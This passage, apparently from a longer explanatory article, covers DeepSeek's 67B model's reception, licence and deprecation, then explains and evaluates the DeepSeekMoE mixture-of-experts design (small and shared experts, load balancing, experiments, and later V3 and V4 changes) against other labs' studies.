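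DeepSeek also had many competitors. VentureBeat listed Baidu's Ernie 4.0, 01.AI's Yi 34B, and Alibaba's Qwen models, which went up to 72 billion parameters. It noted that Yi 34B had already matched or beaten Llama 2 70B at half the size, so DeepSeek's main claim no longer set it apart. Twelve days after DeepSeek's release, the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that scores 118.0 on Epoch AI's index, above Llama 2 70B.

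### Withdrawn answers

Users soon found that DeepSeek Chat removed some answers about China. VentureBeat described a user's post on X in which the chatbot replaced its answer with a message that the content had been "withdrawn" for security reasons. VentureBeat couldn't tell whether the model itself contained the filter.

McKay ran the model on a local computer, found no such censorship, and attributed the deletions on the website to Chinese regulations. The site deleted answers after the chatbot had written them, which supports this, since it suggests that a separate filter was probably reading the output. But McKay showed only one local conversation. It shows that the deletion message came from the website, but it doesn't rule out that training had influenced what the model would say about Chinese politics.

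### The licence

DeepSeek released the models' code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but released the weights under its own licence, which permitted commercial use subject to conditions. Many descriptions still call the models open source, and software directories list the whole project under the MIT licence. Epoch AI classifies the 67B model as "open weights (restricted use)", the same category as Llama 2. It lists Mixtral and DeepSeek's own R1, released in January 2025, as unrestricted.

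### Interest after January 2025

The 67B's star count on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is a poor measure of interest in the model at its launch in 2023. Users give stars to projects they like, and the 67B's page had 5,912 on 21 February 2025, a month after R1 came out. By 7 April it had 6,283. DeepSeek had not updated the project since February 2024 and had released much better models, so R1's fame probably brought in many of the new visitors.

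The 67B quickly fell behind newer models. *State of AI* (2025), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes it in charts of the leading Chinese and open-weight models over time. On the company's index of seven tests, the 67B scored 20, DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024 scored 46, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 68. Some scores in the report are estimates based on companies' claims. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat (V1)* gave the model 8.4 in April 2026, using Artificial Analysis' data but a different scale, so that score can't be compared with the earlier 20.

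In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat (V1) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* marked the model as deprecated and found no company still offering it as an online service. Anyone who wants to use it now has to run the model's weights on their own hardware.

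## How does DeepSeekMoE work, and does the evidence support its design?

Making a dense model like the 67B larger also increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) weakens this link by replacing the feed-forward network in most layers with a set of networks called experts and running only a few of them for each token. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed two changes to the usual MoE design in *DeepSeekMoE*, and DeepSeek's flagship models have used both ever since.

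### An ordinary MoE layer

When a token reaches the experts, the model represents it as a list of numbers, u. Each expert i has its own list of the same length, eᵢ, which training adjusts. A small component called the router compares the lists and picks the experts:

1. It multiplies u and eᵢ number by number and adds up the products, which gives each expert a raw score, u · eᵢ.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into affinities, which are positive and add up to 1.
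3. The router keeps the K experts with the highest affinities.
4. The layer runs those experts, multiplies each output by its affinity, and adds the results to u.

In symbols:

sᵢ = exp(u · eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · eⱼ)

output = u + Σᵢ gᵢ × FFNᵢ(u)

where gᵢ equals sᵢ for the K selected experts and zero for the others.

Suppose a layer has four experts with raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives affinities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If K is 2, the output is u + 0.64 × FFN₁(u) + 0.24 × FFN₂(u). The other two experts need no computation for this token, but their parameters still take up memory.

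### Smaller experts and shared experts

Earlier MoE models often had only 8 or 16 experts in a layer and used one or two per token. Dai and colleagues saw two problems with this. With so few experts, each one receives very different tokens and has to hold unrelated kinds of knowledge. Tokens that go to different experts may also need some of the same knowledge, so several experts learn it and waste parameters on duplicates.

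To separate unrelated knowledge, DeepSeekMoE cuts each expert into m smaller ones and runs m times as many. The parameter count and computation stay the same, but the router has far more combinations to choose from. Picking 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Cutting each expert into four and picking 8 of the resulting 64 allows 4,426,165,368.

*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives a simple example of why combinations help, in which a model has to handle three topics in three languages. If it uses one expert at a time, it needs nine, one for each pairing, but if it uses two at a time, it can cover every pairing with six, three for the topics and three for the languages. A model benefits from this only if the router learns which combinations work, and the number of possible combinations doesn't show whether it has.

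To avoid duplicates, DeepSeekMoE sets aside Kₛ shared experts, which run for every token and are meant to hold the common knowledge. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of this idea to Rajbhandari and colleagues, who had arrived at it in 2022 for engineering reasons. The router then picks Kₛ fewer experts, so the computation doesn't grow. If a standard layer would have had N experts and used K of them, the full DeepSeekMoE layer is

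output = u + Σ FFNᵢ(u) [for the Kₛ shared experts] + Σ gᵢ × FFNᵢ(u) [for the mN − Kₛ routed experts]

where gᵢ equals sᵢ for the mK − Kₛ routed experts with the highest affinities and zero for the others. The shared experts have no affinity, so their outputs count in full. With N = 16, K = 2, m = 4 and Kₛ = 1, the layer runs one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed ones. That leaves 553,270,671 combinations, an eighth as many as without the shared expert.

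### Load balancing

A router can keep picking the same few experts, because the ones it picks get more training and improve, while the rest learn almost nothing. Uneven routing also wastes time when the experts are on different chips, because the idle chips have to wait for the busy ones.

Dai and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty, called a balance loss, to the prediction error that training minimizes:

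balance loss = α × Σᵢ fᵢ × Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the average affinity of routed expert i, and fᵢ is the number of tokens sent to it divided by the number it would get if routing were perfectly even. With even routing, every fᵢ is 1 and the affinities add up to 1, so the loss is α. If every token goes to the same 7 of 63 experts, fᵢ is 63/7 = 9 for those seven and zero for the rest. The loss is then 9α if those seven also have all the affinity, and it falls toward α as the affinities become equal.

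Training can't adjust fᵢ directly, because fᵢ is a count, but it can lower the affinities of overused experts. The factor α has to be small, since pushing too hard for even routing can send tokens to worse experts. Dai and colleagues used 0.01 in their small experiments and 0.001 in the 16B model. For models with experts on several chips, they added a second loss that balances the work between chips and lets the workloads of individual experts vary more.

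### The 2B experiments

To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained a series of small models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. They mainly compared DeepSeekMoE with GShard, an older Google design that runs 2 of 16 full-sized experts. Both models had about 2 billion parameters and activated 0.3 billion of them per token. The table gives their loss (lower is better) on the Pile, a standard collection of English text, and their scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test.

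| Model | Experts run per token | Trillion FLOPs per 2,000 tokens | Pile loss | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | – | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared and 7 of 63 | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| Dense model with the same total size | all 16 | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

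DeepSeekMoE's loss was 0.059 lower than GShard's with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, which means it gave the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. GShard needed 1.5 times the expert parameters to match that loss. A dense model with the same total number of parameters, which Dai and colleagues treat as the upper limit for an MoE model, had a loss only 0.002 lower than DeepSeekMoE's and used almost six times the computation.

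This is strong evidence for the whole design at this size, though every model used the same learning rate and batch size, which may have suited some better than others. Still, the advantage held in a larger test, where a DeepSeekMoE model with 13.3 billion parameters beat a GShard model with 19.8 billion on eight of ten benchmarks.

### Which of the two changes helped?

Dai and colleagues also added the changes to GShard one at a time, keeping the numbers of total and activated parameters constant. Making one of the two active experts shared improved scores on most of the six benchmarks they plotted. Splitting each expert in two, and then in four, improved overall performance each time.

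All the models with smaller experts in this comparison also had a shared expert. The team then varied how many of 64 small experts were shared, and got a Pile loss of 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. These differences are tiny, and the team didn't include a model with no shared experts in this series, which would have been the most informative case. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for smaller experts than for shared ones.

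Another experiment shows that the model depends on its shared expert, but not that the design is better. When the team switched off the shared expert in the trained model and ran one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. Dai and colleagues concluded that routed experts can't replace the shared one. But the model had trained with the shared expert running for every token, so it was bound to depend on it. A model trained without one might have done just as well.

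The same objection applies to the DeepSeekMoE paper's evidence that the routed experts duplicate one another less. Blocking the experts the router scored highest for each token raised DeepSeekMoE's loss more than that of the larger GShard model. This fits the idea that each expert holds something unique, but it also means the model's performance suffers more when routing goes wrong.

In a more convincing test, DeepSeek trained a new model from scratch with only 3 of the 63 routed experts active, plus the shared one. The model outperformed GShard while using half as many active expert parameters.

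### The 16B model

DeepSeekMoE 16B has 16.4 billion parameters and activates 2.8 billion for each token. Every layer except the first has 2 shared experts and 64 routed experts, 6 of which run for each token. Each expert is a quarter of the standard size. The first layer is dense because routing there took especially long to balance. Dai and colleagues avoided smaller experts because these can reduce computational efficiency.

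DeepSeek trained its MoE model on 2 trillion tokens from the same collection used for the dense DeepSeek 7B, so the two can be compared directly. The MoE model used 40.5% as much computation as the dense one.

| Test | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeekMoE 16B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 22.2 | 25.5 |
| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 26.2 | 26.8 |
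| MMLU | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| C-Eval | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| CMMLU | 47.2 | 42.5 |

The MoE model was better than the 7B at recalling facts but worse at multiple-choice exams. Dai and colleagues attribute its better recall to the large number of parameters in its experts, since earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of a model's knowledge. They attribute its weaker exam results to having fewer attention parameters, about 0.5 billion compared with 2.5 billion in the 7B. A version of the 7B with fewer attention parameters had also struggled on MMLU-like tests.

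That explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by training a 16B model with more attention parameters. Practice with multiple-choice questions may also matter, as it did when DeepSeek trained the 7B chat model on extra ones. After both models had the same chat training, the 7B's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 2.5 on MMLU and from 4.7 to 1.9 on CMMLU, but grew from 4.4 to 4.7 on C-Eval.

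The comparison shows that an MoE model can match a dense one with much less computation. It doesn't show how much of the saving comes from small or shared experts, because no GShard model of this size was trained on the same data. The 16B model also needs more memory, about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than twice as much as the 7B but still fits on one 40-gigabyte chip. Dai and colleagues said that with well-optimized software, it could run nearly 2.5 times as fast as a dense 7B model.

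### The 145B trial run

The January 2024 preprint also describes an unfinished model with 145 billion parameters, which uses 4 shared experts and 12 of 128 routed ones. Dai and colleagues compared it with the dense 67B, a GShard model and a version with half as many active experts, each after training on 245 billion tokens.

| | DeepSeek 67B | GShard 137B | DeepSeekMoE 145B | DeepSeekMoE 142B, half the experts active |
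|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activated parameters | 67.4B | 21.6B | 22.2B | 12.2B |
| Computation, compared with the 67B | 100% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 18.2% |
| Pile loss | 1.905 | 1.961 | 1.876 | 1.888 |
| TriviaQA | 57.2 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 59.8 |
| MMLU | 45.1 | 26.3 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

DeepSeekMoE 145B again clearly beat GShard 137B, and it matched the dense 67B model overall with less than a third of the computation. As with the 16B model, it had better recall but a lower MMLU score than the dense model. GShard 137B has the same number of layers and the same width, but its MMLU score was close to the 25 that guessing would give, which suggests that attention doesn't fully explain DeepSeekMoE's lower score.

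These are early results. The 67B eventually trained on eight times as much text and reached 71.3 on MMLU, and we can't tell from the trial whether the MoE model would have done as well with that much training. DeepSeek planned to finish and release the 145B, but the next large model it released was DeepSeek-V2.

### What DeepSeek changed later

DeepSeek kept small and shared experts as its models grew, but activated a smaller and smaller part of each model:

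| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts | Activated parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2 | 6 of 64 | 2.8B of 16.4B | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 8 of 256 | 37B of 671B | 5.5% |
| V4-Flash | 1 | 6 of 256 | 13B of 284B | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro | 1 | 6 of 384 | 49B of 1.6T | 3.1% |
| V4.1-Flash | 1 | 6 of 384 | 16B of 552B | 2.9% |

V4.1-Flash activates 16 billion parameters when it writes and only 8 billion when it reads a prompt.

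The main change in V3 was to load balancing. V3 gives each expert a bias, bᵢ, and selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, it lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the others by the same small amount. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the bias affects only which experts run, not how much their outputs count. V3 can therefore even out the load without a large penalty that competes with accurate prediction. V3 also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately.

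*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V3 keeps a very weak balance loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, though people sometimes say it has none. The 2026 models also keep one, with a weight of 0.0001.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes only "minor adjustments" to the MoE design. V4 uses a different scoring function, and its first three layers assign experts by a fixed rule based on the token instead of a learned router. In the 2B experiments, a model that used such a rule in every layer had a loss of 1.932, worse than GShard, so DeepSeek evidently found such a rule useful only in the early layers.

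V4's loss also spiked sometimes during training, a problem that the small experiments had not shown. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. It capped those values and, after a spike, temporarily selected experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The company says it doesn't fully understand why these measures work.

The newest version also handles images. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), image and text tokens may favour different experts, so experts can receive equal numbers of tokens overall but unequal numbers of each type. The model therefore keeps separate biases for image and text tokens.

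### Do small experts help in other labs' tests?

Other researchers have confirmed that smaller experts help, up to a point. An earlier scaling law by Krajewski and colleagues, set out in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), implies that loss keeps falling as experts shrink. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found a limit. Their team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models and measured granularity, which they define as

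granularity = 2 × width of the model / width of one expert

Higher granularity means smaller experts. With parameter count and computation fixed, loss fell as granularity increased from 2 to about 12, and rose beyond that. Uneven routing lowered the best granularity, favouring larger experts, so better load balancing may make smaller experts worthwhile.

In *MobileMoE*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests at Meta on models small enough for phones. They found large gains from splitting each expert into as many as eight parts, but going from eight to sixteen lowered the loss by less than 0.01 and made training take about 50% longer. They measure expert size differently from Tian, on whose scale eight parts equal a granularity of 4 and sixteen equal 8. The two studies don't conflict, because loss still fell slightly between 4 and 8, but too little to justify the extra training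 time. By the same formula, DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1 models have granularities between 4.0 and 4.7, close to Meta's choice.

### Do shared experts help?

The evidence on shared experts is weaker, and labs disagree about whether to use them. Moonlight-16B-A3B has 2 shared experts and activates 6 of 64 routed ones, the same as DeepSeekMoE 16B, according to *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE used 4 shared experts and activated 4 of 60 routed ones, but Alibaba's later Qwen3 MoE models activate 8 of 128 and have no shared experts. OLMoE, another open model, also has none. All of these models have many small experts, so the labs disagree only about the shared ones.

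Several studies favour shared experts. Tian and colleagues replaced routed experts with shared ones while keeping the number of active experts constant. Models with no shared experts usually did worse than models with a few. The best proportion was about 17% of the active experts in smaller training runs and 8% in larger ones, so they recommend a single shared expert, though they consider the effect secondary. Chen and colleagues replaced four of eight active experts with one shared expert four times as large, and got a lower loss and faster training.

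*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small MoE networks to imitate one layer of a model with 70 million parameters. The error fell from 0.0297 without a shared expert to 0.0228 with one that had half the neurons, a clear gain, but on a task far from training a full language model. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same accuracy.

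Other results are less favourable. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), a shared expert raised scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but made little difference on two other benchmarks and sometimes lowered the score.

*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to DeepSeekMoE's design. They trained models of four sizes, from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with two shared experts or none. The shared experts helped when 6 experts were active in total, but the benefit shrank or disappeared as the number rose to 10. Increasing the number of active experts from 6 to 10 improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.87 to 2.23 points in models without shared experts. In models with them, the change ranged from an improvement of 0.58 points to a worsening of 0.03.

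Like DeepSeek, they found that switching off a shared expert does far more damage than switching off a routed one, but they see this as a drawback. If the shared experts produce most of the layer's output, choosing different routed experts makes little difference, so the router has trouble learning which ones are best.

Li, Ma and colleagues trained their models on at most 12.8 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used for DeepSeekMoE 16B, so the effect may fade with longer training. They also trained the versions with and without shared experts on different numbers of chips with different batch sizes, which could account for part of the gap. Their tests used two shared experts, while DeepSeek has used only one since V3. They propose changing the routing, not dropping shared experts. Under their change, some of the selected experts contribute almost nothing early in training, which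 leaves the router fewer combinations to learn. With this routing, the models with shared experts beat those without in every case they tested.
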